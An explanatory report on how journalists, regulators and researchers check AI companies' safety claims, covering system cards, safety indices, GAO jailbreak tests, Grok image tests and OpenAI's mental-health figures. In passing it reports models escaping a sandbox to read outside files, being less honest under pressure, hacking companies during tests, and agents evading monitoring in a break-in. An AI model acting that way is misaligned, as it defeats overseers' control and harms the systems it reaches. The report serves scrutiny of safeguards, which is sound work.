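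Some of these claims are easier to check than others. An outsider with an API account could try to jailbreak Gemini, and the results might well contradict Google's claim. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat its count without access to private records. OpenAI's comparison falls in between. Outsiders could build similar tasks, but they would need OpenAI's help to run Sol without its production safeguards.

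Companies also make claims without numbers in their summaries, which may be all a hurried reader sees. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that the model maintained "high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests". "High" could mean 95% or 99.9%, and "single-turn" restricts the claim to requests made in one message. OpenAI writes in its safety overview that Astra achieved a "Pareto improvement" over Sol in handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding needless refusals of harmless ones, meaning that it got better on at least one of the two without getting worse on the other. This is more informative than a refusal rate alone, which a company could raise to 100% by making the model refuse everything. OpenAI tested the models on challenging requests from real use and from human attackers, so even an exact failure rate would not show how often they fail for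 ordinary users.

### What the transparency and safety indices measure

Two projects compare companies' disclosures side by side. One of them, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), is the latest edition of a Stanford-led index. It scored thirteen companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models are like, and how people use them. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but some of that fall may be due to new questions and newly added companies, so it may overstate any decline in transparency. Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores, and a colleague independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

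IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), those two companies share no information about their training data, the risks of their models or the steps they take to reduce them. Outsiders who want to check their safeguards therefore have no published claims to start from.

The index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, also breaks the scores down by type of customer. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than the other nine, especially about the data and other resources that go into a model (the "upstream" part), where they averaged around five times as many points. Stanford HAI attributes the pattern of scores mainly to how far each company chooses to prioritise transparency. The gap suggests that customers matter too, perhaps because businesses,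 unlike ordinary users, can ask for documents before signing a contract.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on more than disclosure. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies from published documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. It organized the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

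Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+ (2.66, where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI with a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind with a C (2.01). Meta got a D+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The top three all scored higher on information sharing (B+, B- and B-) than on risk assessment (C+ each). Risk assessment includes outside testing before release and independent review of a company's own evaluations, so that grade is more relevant to how well others have checked a company's claims.

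Neither index verifies that companies' disclosures are true. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation. It also has difficulty telling a company with poor practices from one that discloses little about good ones. A company that published a false refusal rate with a detailed account of its method would probably get more credit for disclosure than one that had an excellent filter but did not disclose it.

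For the area called current harms, the safety index uses results from outside benchmarks that test models directly, such as Stanford's HELM Safety. The institute says readers should treat these results as a floor, because benchmarks miss many real harms, including self-harm and deaths linked to chatbots.

Other indicators have little to do with whether a safeguard works. A company gets credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. Each area counts for a sixth of the total, so a company that improved from a D to a B+ in information sharing would gain almost 0.4 points overall without changing any safeguard. Rewarding better information sharing may be reasonable, since it gives outsiders more to check, but the overall grade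 is a poor guide to how well a company's filters work.

The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and before any of the three companies published the claims in the table.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

In spring 2025, two of the leading companies released important models without the usual documents. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had committed to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had undergone testing before release and that a report with more safety information was "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published one.

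When the card did appear, an expert on AI governance criticised it as meagre and worrisome, Fortune reported. The expert was also concerned about safety results for fine-tuned versions, such as those a company adapts for coding or cybersecurity, because these versions can behave very differently from the original model. Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as long and drew similar criticism.

OpenAI said it would not publish a technical safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model", contrasting it with reasoning models such as o3. This argument has some merit, since a weaker model is less likely to give useful help with a weapon. But a weaker model can still give a suicidal user a terrible answer. This approach also lets the company decide which models are advanced enough to need a report.

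Readers can also lose track of which version a company tested. In a May 2025 update to the Gemini card, Google DeepMind explained that the model it had called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" was now "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)", and that "Preview" now referred to a newer version. Someone who had noted a result for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" before the update could easily have attributed it to the newer one afterwards.

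Publication has since become more regular. OpenAI promised to publish Astra's card on launch day, and California's SB 53 has made some of this voluntary practice a legal duty. Google now publishes safety reports for its frontier models. Google DeepMind says these contain its full evaluation results and its mitigation plans. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a public list, shows the card for Gemini 4 Argon as "Updated 13 October 2026". The list gives only the latest date for each card, so a reader cannot tell from it when Google first published the card or what it changed. OpenAI's change log for Astra is better in this respect.

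### The same model with fewer safeguards

An accurate card can still mislead readers who assume that it describes every copy of the model, because some customers get copies with fewer restrictions. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model. It offered a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers the same underlying model under the name Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards lifted in some areas. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers at first. *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon in October with added safeguards and targeted access for cyber defenders.

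Companies have a good reason to do this. The people who defend a hospital's network need to find its flaws before attackers do, and a filter for hacking requests would get in their way. But a refusal rate for Fable 5 may not hold for Mythos 5. Anthropic also states that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. That figure measures how often the safeguards interrupt customers, including false alarms, but not how many attacks get through.

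Outsiders have even more trouble learning about the copies of a model that a company runs internally. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a press briefing where Alan Chan and Sam Manning of the think tank GovAI warned that labs often run their most powerful models with key safeguards switched off. Chan said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". He thought that running them without cyber safeguards was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, but he did not point to a specific case. Based on those incidents, he suggested that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent the conditions in which the model has been used.

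Chan and Manning had just published a paper with OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders among its co-authors. That paper is about AI speeding up its own development in future, so their involvement doesn't show that they endorse what Chan and Manning said at the briefing. The companies' own admissions are better evidence. Gioino reports that OpenAI acknowledged deliberately leaving its safeguards off for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In July, Anthropic disclosed that when Claude models hacked three companies in its own tests, they lacked the monitoring and filters that come with the public versions.

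A company that wants to know how well a model can hack has to remove the filter, or it will measure the filter instead. Switching safeguards off for a test is therefore not careless in itself, but the test's safety then depends much more on whatever else is supposed to contain the model.

OpenAI has replied that, based on retrospective testing, it believes the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It has since added stronger ones for Astra, and says it also monitors for misaligned behaviour in internal use. The reply is plausible and counts in favour of the public product. But if it is right, OpenAI had safeguards that worked and was not using them on the test machines, where they were needed. A system card that described those safeguards accurately would not have warned anyone about those machines. The evidence for the reply is also OpenAI's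 own, and the company's technical report on the incident showed that its monitoring at the time failed to flag what the agents were doing.

In its July index, the Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after. An easier improvement would be for every card to state whether each safeguard is on in the app, the API, special versions for selected customers, staff use and test machines. Companies could do this without helping attackers get past a particular filter, although they might reasonably keep some details of their internal security private.

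### Why a written claim is useful

System cards are useful to outsiders even when outsiders cannot check the claims immediately. A company that tells a journalist its new model is "much safer" can later say it meant something else. A card commits the company to a dated statement about a named model, which others can test and which may become evidence in a legal complaint.

In the Opus 5 system card, for example, Anthropic writes that the model's safeguards match those of Fable 5, except that Opus 5 may now look for vulnerabilities in source code at all access levels. The safeguards still block the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software, because attackers use that kind of search more often. An outsider with an account could test this by asking the model to look for vulnerabilities in both kinds of code. The passage also records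 that the company loosened a safeguard, which customers might not otherwise have noticed.

Independent tests are much easier to interpret when there is a claim to compare them with. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested the safeguards of four models under identical conditions. It could break those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but not those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results apply only to the models tested, so they neither confirm nor refute what Google later wrote about Gemini 4 Argon. But someone could run the same tests on Argon and compare the results with Google's section on jailbreaks.

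Companies also disclose unflattering findings in their system cards. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. It also reports that the model is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. These admissions make the card more credible than an advertisement, but Anthropic itself rated the sandbox incident as low severity, and readers cannot tell what the company left out.

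A card can serve as a fixed reference only if its original wording stays available. Google DeepMind says it may update its model cards, for example with new evaluations when it revises a model, and OpenAI changed Astra's card within a week. Both are reasonable, since correcting an error is better than leaving it in place. Anyone planning to test a claim later should save a dated copy of the card and record the exact version of the model.

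## Tests of public chatbots by journalists, campaigners and the US government

Anyone with an account can check some of a company's claims about its chatbot by asking for something the company says it has blocked. This is a black-box test, meaning the tester sees only inputs and outputs. In 2026 Reuters reporters tested Grok's limits on sexualised images, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked four chatbots for help with planning attacks, and a non-profit asked seven AI products about voting. Much of the argument afterwards was about which claim the results contradicted and which version of the product the testers had used.

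### Grok's limits on sexualised images

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also answers users publicly on Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, many people began asking it to undress women and children in photographs. Because Grok posted the results on X, outsiders could count them, which they cannot do with private chats. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites one analysis that found as many as 6,700 sexualised images an hour over 24 hours. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, examined more than 20,000 images from Grok. DW reports that more than half showed people in "minimal attire", and 2% of those people appeared to be minors.

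The first admission of a fault came in an early January post from Grok's own account: "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). Grok generates posts for that account automatically, so this is weak evidence of what xAI's staff knew or were doing.

X then let only paying users alter images, but the feature would still do the same things for them. In mid-January X announced that it had blocked altered images of "real people in revealing clothing" everywhere, and newly generated images of that kind in places where they are illegal. LBC noted that X had not specified whether people could still make such images in Grok's standalone app and then share them on X. Guardian reporters gave the app photographs of clothed women and asked it to show them in bikinis. It produced short videos of the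 women undressing, which was more than the reporters had requested.

Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a larger test. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked it to put the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. They often added that the subject had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) on 14–16 January and for 29 of 43 (67%) on 27–28 January, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carried the story.

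The samples are too small to show whether the lower second figure means that xAI was tightening the safeguard. If nothing had changed between the two dates, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The second batch is still more damaging than the first. The first began at about the time of X's announcement, so some of those images may have come from a system that engineers were still updating. The second came nearly two weeks after the announcement and five days after Reuters had asked the company for comment.

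Reuters also counted how often Grok went ahead after a warning. In 31 of the first 45 successes, the reporters had told it that the subject was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. Such warnings therefore didn't reliably stop it. To tell whether they had any effect, a reader would need to know how many of the ten refused prompts contained them.

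Whether the test contradicts X's claim depends on how one reads the claim. X had promised to block images of real people in revealing clothing, but the reporters asked for provocative and humiliating poses, which only partly overlap with that category. Reuters also describes the new limits as curbs on Grok's public output, so they may not have applied to the private chatbot. X could probably defend the announcement on these grounds, but an ordinary user would have wrongly concluded from it that Grok no longer made sexualised pictures of people against their will.

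The company could have cleared up much of this by saying which products the block covered. X and xAI did not answer questions about what, if anything, they had changed between the two batches, according to the Irish Examiner. The reporters could not determine this from black-box tests, nor could they tell whether the block was missing from the product they used, switched off, or on but letting most of their requests through.

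Some officials had already acted on the announcement. The Independent reports that Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok and that Ofcom, the British media regulator, called the new limits "a welcome development". The European Commission, which announced an investigation into X on 26 January, said it would assess the changes carefully. California's attorney general and Ofcom had opened their own investigations earlier. Investigators with legal powers can demand the release records that would show where the block was running, so the reporters' counts are most useful as a reason to request those records.

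### The GAO's covert tests

The GAO investigates for the US Congress and usually audits federal programmes. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a covert test of the four most-used chatbots as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. With advice from experts, the investigators chose two scenarios, a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device and an attack on the electricity grid. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and labelled the chatbots A to D in the results so that readers could not identify them.

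Brinsa (2026) writes in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full report, that GAO's investigators started with prompts prepared in advance from published sources, and that these failed on all four platforms. The investigators had decided to stop testing a chatbot once it gave them potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. They later got past the safeguards of all four, in under 12 hours each. GAO describes the techniques it used as common.

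The investigators then checked whether the material would work in practice. They consulted specialists, including a bomb squad commander, and visited some of the locations, but built nothing. Brinsa explains that "viable" meant a person would probably be able to carry out a plan based on the information, which is a weaker standard than showing that the plan would succeed. They could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints.

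ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that all four companies told the GAO they continually test their systems, update their safeguards and have several layers of security to catch wrongdoing. They also said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. These claims are too general for the test to contradict. The result would contradict a stronger claim, such as "our chatbot cannot be used to plan an attack", because a single success is enough to disprove it.

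One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%. If all four chatbots were equally easy to get past, four successes in four attempts would raise that lower limit to about 47%, but nobody knows whether they were. The GAO's result therefore can't be used to rank the four, especially as the scenarios differed and were assigned at random. Other projects are designed to compare chatbots. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) reports on an investigation in which CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and ran hundreds of tests on ten chatbots.

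The GAO also did not measure how much the chatbots add to what an attacker could do without them. It acknowledges the information was not new, but says the chatbots combined it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. Saving that time could matter a great deal to someone with little patience or expertise. To measure the saving, a study would need a second group doing the same task with only a search engine.

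According to Brinsa, OpenAI told the GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the exercise and judged that three fell short of its current policy. That is a failure rate of only 0.9% per response, yet the GAO judged that the conversation as a whole had produced a viable plan. Both judgments can be right, because a tester who spends hours on one goal may need only a few bad answers, and may also combine answers that are acceptable individually. A more useful figure for this kind of risk is the share of determined attempts that end with usable material. OpenAI's count is also weaker evidence because the company did the grading itself, and the public cannot repeat it, since the GAO withheld the details to prevent misuse.

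The companies' handling of the accounts shows how little an outside tester can see. After the testing ended, one company suspended the investigators' account. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and the GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error, though the companies presumably know. A real attacker suspended after receiving a plan could still use it, but the suspension would stop them from returning with further questions.

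### Whether the safeguards failed

News reports described the result differently. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) says the guardrails "failed to prevent" the investigators from developing attack plans, while *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) says investigators "could bypass safeguards". The GAO's written account is closer to the second version, because its prompts triggered the safeguards and it then circumvented them. But The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), an automated comparison of the coverage by eleven outlets, quotes Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for the work, as telling reporters that the safeguards had "failed". Walsh added that the GAO had tested each company only once.

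Describing safeguards as "circumvented" rather than "failed" affects what a reader will conclude about the companies' claims. "Circumvented" implies that the safeguards existed, were switched on and recognised the danger, which are the first two parts of a mitigation claim. "Failed" means that they did not achieve their purpose, which can be true even if they detected the danger and responded.

"Failed" seems the fairer word for the public to use, provided that they keep Walsh's reference to a single test. Companies install these safeguards because some users will try to get round them, so the safeguards have to withstand common methods of doing so. The case for that word would be weaker if the GAO had needed a specialist team and several months. But "failed" can also suggest that the chatbots answered as soon as they were asked, when in fact they refused at first. A casual or impulsive user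 might well have given up after those refusals, and the safeguards would then have prevented something.

A company could also publish an accurate refusal rate that this test would not contradict. Anthropic's later claim about Claude Opus 5, for instance, covered only harmful requests made in a single message. If the GAO had stopped after its prepared prompts, it would have reported that four chatbots refused every one. The result fits better with AISI's experience that specialists who kept trying got past every system's safeguards.

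The GAO dated its report 16 October and released it on 18 November, about seven months after the tests began. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all launched new models. The companies say they have since improved their safeguards. That may well be true, but it is a new mitigation claim, and only a new test would check it. The GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, so they could repeat the conversations on their current products and publish how many still succeed. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked for the investigation, plans a hearing on AI risks in January. The hearing would be a good time to ask for those figures.

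### Voting answers and the version under test

The third test was about mistakes, with no attacker involved. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a non-profit commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to put common voter questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, give interim results from 151,872 answers about 63 close races. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, which is a sensible way to imitate real use, although people may phrase questions differently to a chatbot.

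In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote stated a fact that was outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in one voting answer in three, Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten. When the researchers asked a subset of the questions in both English and Spanish, 32% of the Spanish answers were refusals, errors or blanks, compared with 14% of the English ones.

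Testers partly choose what counts as a bad answer. The States United Democracy Center tested ChatGPT and Google's AI separately on whether they sent voters to their state's official election website, and they did so less than half the time. An answer can give the right deadline and still fail that test. A chatbot that refuses every difficult question will make few factual errors, so readers need to see the refusal rate alongside the error rate.

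Anthropic objected to the version of Claude tested. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that the company told NPR that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface. Microsoft, which makes Copilot, did not dispute the version tested and said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

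Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. In a web chatbot, the company gives the model its own instructions and usually a search tool, and sometimes adds a notice that points to an official source. Customers who use the developer interface, or API, make most of these choices themselves. This matters especially for voting questions, because a model without search relies on its training data, which may end before the state set this year's deadlines. The same model could then give last year's date through the API and the correct one in the web chatbot.

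There was a similar dispute in 2024 over a test of AI models on voters' questions. The researchers had used the developer interfaces, and acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these do not always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. Experts rated half of the answers inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2, for example, invented a service through which Californians could vote by text message. A Meta spokesperson replied that Llama 2 was a model for developers, not something the public would use for election questions. The researchers pointed out in *AI doesn't have all the answers* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) that public chatbots such as Perplexity Labs and Poe were already running on Llama 2.

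That answer applies to Anthropic too. If its election safeguards work only in its own apps, the finding should not count against those apps, but it would still apply to other companies' products built on Claude, unless those companies add their own safeguards. By replying this way, Anthropic defends the third part of the mitigation claim, about the rate, but limits the fourth, about coverage.

The dispute about the web interface could easily be settled by putting the same questions to the API and web versions on the same day and having graders mark the answers without knowing which version gave them. If Claude is wrong in one answer in three through the API and only one in ten on the web, about fifty questions on each would usually be enough to show the difference. The word "comparable" means little unless readers know how many questions were asked. Anthropic could also be more definite than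 "may have been inactive", since it knows which safeguards it applies to its API.

Testers can avoid most of this trouble by recording the product, the interface, the exact model, the date, the type of account, the language, the country and whether search was on. The country mattered in the Grok case because X had tied part of its block to local law. The GAO's investigators presumably know what they tested, but they withheld information about the models and the details of the results from their report, so nobody outside the four companies can repeat their work exactly. Withholding this is defensible for material about explosives, but testers of voting answers have no such reason and should publish everything.

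### What testers risk

A good test of a safeguard often breaks the company's rules. OpenAI's terms of use of December 2024, for example, forbid customers to bypass its safety measures, as a private researcher copying the GAO's tests would do. The usual penalty is the loss of the account. In a 2024 article in IEEE Spectrum, the artist Reid Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus reported that Midjourney banned Southen after Southen tested whether its image generator reproduced stills from films, and did so again when Southen opened a new account. A banned journalist loses a subscription fee, but a ban can end an academic study halfway through. The risk of a ban may also make researchers avoid testing for the harms most likely to trigger one, including self-harm.

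Lawsuits are rarer and more frightening. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over how it collected data for research on hate speech on the platform. A court dismissed the case in 2024, but an appeal was still pending in early 2026. Even a defendant who wins may spend years and a lot of money on the case, which a small non-profit has to consider before it publishes.

Testers may also worry about criminal law. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal law against hacking. This policy does not stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether it covers someone who tests a chatbot for bad voting advice, which is not a typical security flaw. Researchers also asked for an exemption from copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks so that they could test generative AI. The US Copyright Office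 recommended against one in 2024, partly because it thought the obstacles came from the platforms' control of their accounts rather than from the ban.

Some tests are illegal even if the company permits them. Making sexual images of children is a crime in many countries, and a tester who got a model to produce them would be committing it. The Reuters reporters used pictures of consenting adults and did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their test does not show whether the model would have produced either. In November 2025 the British government proposed a law to let authorised bodies, such as child-protection charities, test whether models can produce sexual images of children.

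The best-known general proposal is *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues. They want AI companies to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and report their findings responsibly. Companies would also promise not to close these researchers' accounts for the research, or at least to give them an independent appeal. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support. Companies already run their own access programmes, but Longpre and colleagues object that a company that chooses its testers can favour friendly ones. The EU's rules on access to platform data do not fill this gap, because they give researchers permission to study data but not to attack a chatbot.

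Companies have a fair objection to the second commitment. Closing the accounts of people who keep asking for help with bombs is itself a safeguard, and attackers would quickly claim to be researchers. Registering testers in advance would solve that problem, but the company would then know who they were and could, deliberately or not, give them a better-protected product than everyone else gets. For covert tests, it seems better to verify researchers afterwards. The company would suspend the account as usual. The researcher would then show an independent reviewer a study plan written and dated before the study began, and the company would restore the account if the reviewer was satisfied. The suspension would still interrupt the work, but the researcher could report it as a result.

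## OpenAI's claims about ChatGPT and users in distress

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that it had cut ChatGPT's undesired answers to users in distress by 65–80%. The figures compare an update to ChatGPT's default model, which went live on 3 October, with the version of 15 August. OpenAI counts an answer as undesired if it does not fully comply with the company's own guides to good and bad answers, which it calls taxonomies.

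On 14 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions, according to Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats*. The post of 27 October was the first chance to see the basis for that claim.

OpenAI measured the change in real conversations, with clinicians who graded answers to difficult conversations, and with an automated test.

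| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired answers in real use, against the August model | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers in clinicians' grading, against the older GPT-4o | 39% (677 responses) | 52% (630 responses) | 42% (507 responses) |
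| Pass rate in the automated test, August model and October model | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

At 0.15%, 150,000 of every 100 million people who use ChatGPT in a week have conversations that include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This figure is not evidence that ChatGPT caused their distress. Adding the three shares together would count some people more than once, because one person can show several signs. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that detecting enough of the real cases means accepting some false alarms.

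### What OpenAI did not publish

All the reported reductions are relative, so they don't show how many undesired answers remain. OpenAI gave no rate of undesired answers in real use, before or after the update, and didn't say how many conversations it used to calculate the 65% and 80% figures. It also gave no separate figures for minors. The message shares can't be used to work out the rate of undesired answers, because they count messages from people who seem distressed, whether or not ChatGPT answered them well.

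OpenAI compared only an August model with an October model, so a reader cannot tell whether August was a typical month. OpenAI also does not say whether it used the same detector for both. If it had widened the detector in between to catch milder cases, which are probably easier to answer well, the failure rate would have fallen even if the model had not changed.

Even if the 65% fall for suicide and self-harm is accurate, it doesn't show which safeguard worked. OpenAI attributes the fall to "additional safeguards and the improved model". By then it had also expanded access to crisis hotlines and started sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. This matters to a business that builds its own chatbot on an OpenAI model, because it might get the retrained model without the other measures.

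OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives more detail. The company built the tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, and states that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. This is a sensible way to find faults, but it exaggerates the improvement, because a model looks worse on a test made from its own failures than on one made from another model's failures.

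The two documents are also hard to reconcile. In the blog post, OpenAI describes the October model as 92% "compliant with our desired behaviors" for psychosis and mania. The addendum has what appears to be the same result, 0.926, but labels it "not_unsafe", meaning that the model produced nothing that OpenAI's policy forbids. An answer that is harmless but ignores the person's distress can pass that test. For suicide, the post gives a rise from 77% to 91%, while the addendum lists two self-harm tests, with rises from 87% to 93% and from 81% to 89%. The mismatch may have a simple explanation, such as a different set of conversations, but an outsider would have to ask OpenAI for it.

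The clinicians' grading is the most persuasive part of the evidence, because people with relevant training read the answers, but it also shows the smallest improvement. In August OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor answers in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. If the October update then removed 65% of the remaining poor answers, the total fall since GPT-4o should be at least 1 − 0.75 × 0.35, or about 74%. The clinicians found a fall of 39%. Both figures could be right, since the clinicians graded hard conversations and the 65% comes from real use. But the automated test also used hard conversations, and its failure rate fell by 89% (from 73% to 8%) since August alone, so the automated grader seems to have been more lenient than the clinicians.

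Readers would need the underlying rates to judge whether the 39% reduction could be due to chance. Falls from 60% undesired answers to 37% and from 10% to 6% are both reductions of about 39%. If the clinicians graded equal numbers of answers from each model, the first would be far too large to attribute to chance, while the second would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The higher rates are more likely, given how OpenAI chose the conversations.

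The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was desirable in 71–77% of cases, which OpenAI calls fair. If they approved of about half the answers, two clinicians guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the actual agreement was roughly halfway between chance and unanimity. That is respectable for a question on which professionals differ, but a company could not promise a 1% failure rate by this measure, because the graders would disagree about far more than 1% of the answers.

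Disagreement among the graders would not by itself favour the newer model, but knowing which model wrote each answer might. OpenAI does not say whether it hid this from them. It calls the graders independent, but it drew them from its own network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. More than 170 members of that network helped with the research, and some of them wrote ideal responses or advised on the method. Some graders may therefore have been judging how well the model had learned their colleagues' advice.

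Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, made the best-known public request for more data. In a New York Times essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reworded and republished as *Moral hazard*, he called the October figures a small step and asked for regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter. YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish such reports on other kinds of harm. Adler's main complaint, which Deepfake Watch quotes in the original wording, was that OpenAI gave the prevalence of suicidal planning and psychosis "without comparison to rates from the past few months".

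This request seems reasonable, and such totals would not expose anyone's conversations. The main difficulty is that OpenAI's tools keep changing, so the company warns that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. Statistical agencies often deal with this by running the old and new methods side by side for a period, and OpenAI could do the same.

### Outside tests, and when they took place

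In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published a comparison less favorable to GPT-5. CCDH sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse to both GPT-5 and GPT-4o. Quinn reports that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of them (53%) and GPT-4o to 52 (43%). GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

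The first difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because chance alone would produce a gap of that size about one time in six if the two sets of answers were independent. CCDH could give a firmer answer by counting the prompts on which only one of the models failed. The result is still hard to read as an improvement, although OpenAI had said that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. CCDH's prompts also covered other subjects, so CCDH's result and OpenAI's claim could both be true.

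Chance cannot explain the gap between 99% and 9%, but the meaning of the gap is less clear. GPT-5 tended to end its answers by offering to do more. CCDH regards this as a way to hold users' attention at the expense of safety, which is plausible when the offer is to develop harmful material. In another CCDH test, however, GPT-5 followed a dangerously restrictive diet plan with an offer of a safer one, and a count of all offers includes both kinds.

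The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes the other test. On 16 September 2025, researchers opened an account as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and held two conversations with ChatGPT, one about suicide and self-harm and one about eating disorders. When the chatbot was reluctant, they sometimes said the material was for a presentation. It then wrote, among other things, fictional suicide notes. The researchers reported the 20 most harmful answers through OpenAI's form for European users and received one reply in two weeks, which did not address the content.

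The researchers picked the worst answers from two conversations, so this test doesn't show how often the chatbot fails. It is better evidence about the reporting form, which is also a safeguard. The form accepted all the reports, but a real 13-year-old would have learned almost nothing from using it. Only OpenAI's records could show whether anyone there read the reports.

CCDH ran both tests before the 3 October update, so neither can refute the claim that the update cut bad answers by 65–80%. They do contradict the impression that GPT-5 was already safe for vulnerable users in September. The tests may also miss some safeguards. OpenAI announced on 2 September, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), that it would route sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which spend longer on an answer. A researcher who tests one model through the API would not see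 the effect of this routing.

Sending CCDH's 120 prompts to ChatGPT again after the update would have been a fairer test of the October claim. If the 65% reduction applied to them, harmful answers should have fallen from 63 to about 22, a change too large to miss even in a small test. The result would still have been weak evidence about ordinary users, who rarely write such prompts. ChatGPT now runs newer models, so only OpenAI can repeat the original comparison, if it has kept both versions.

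### Long conversations

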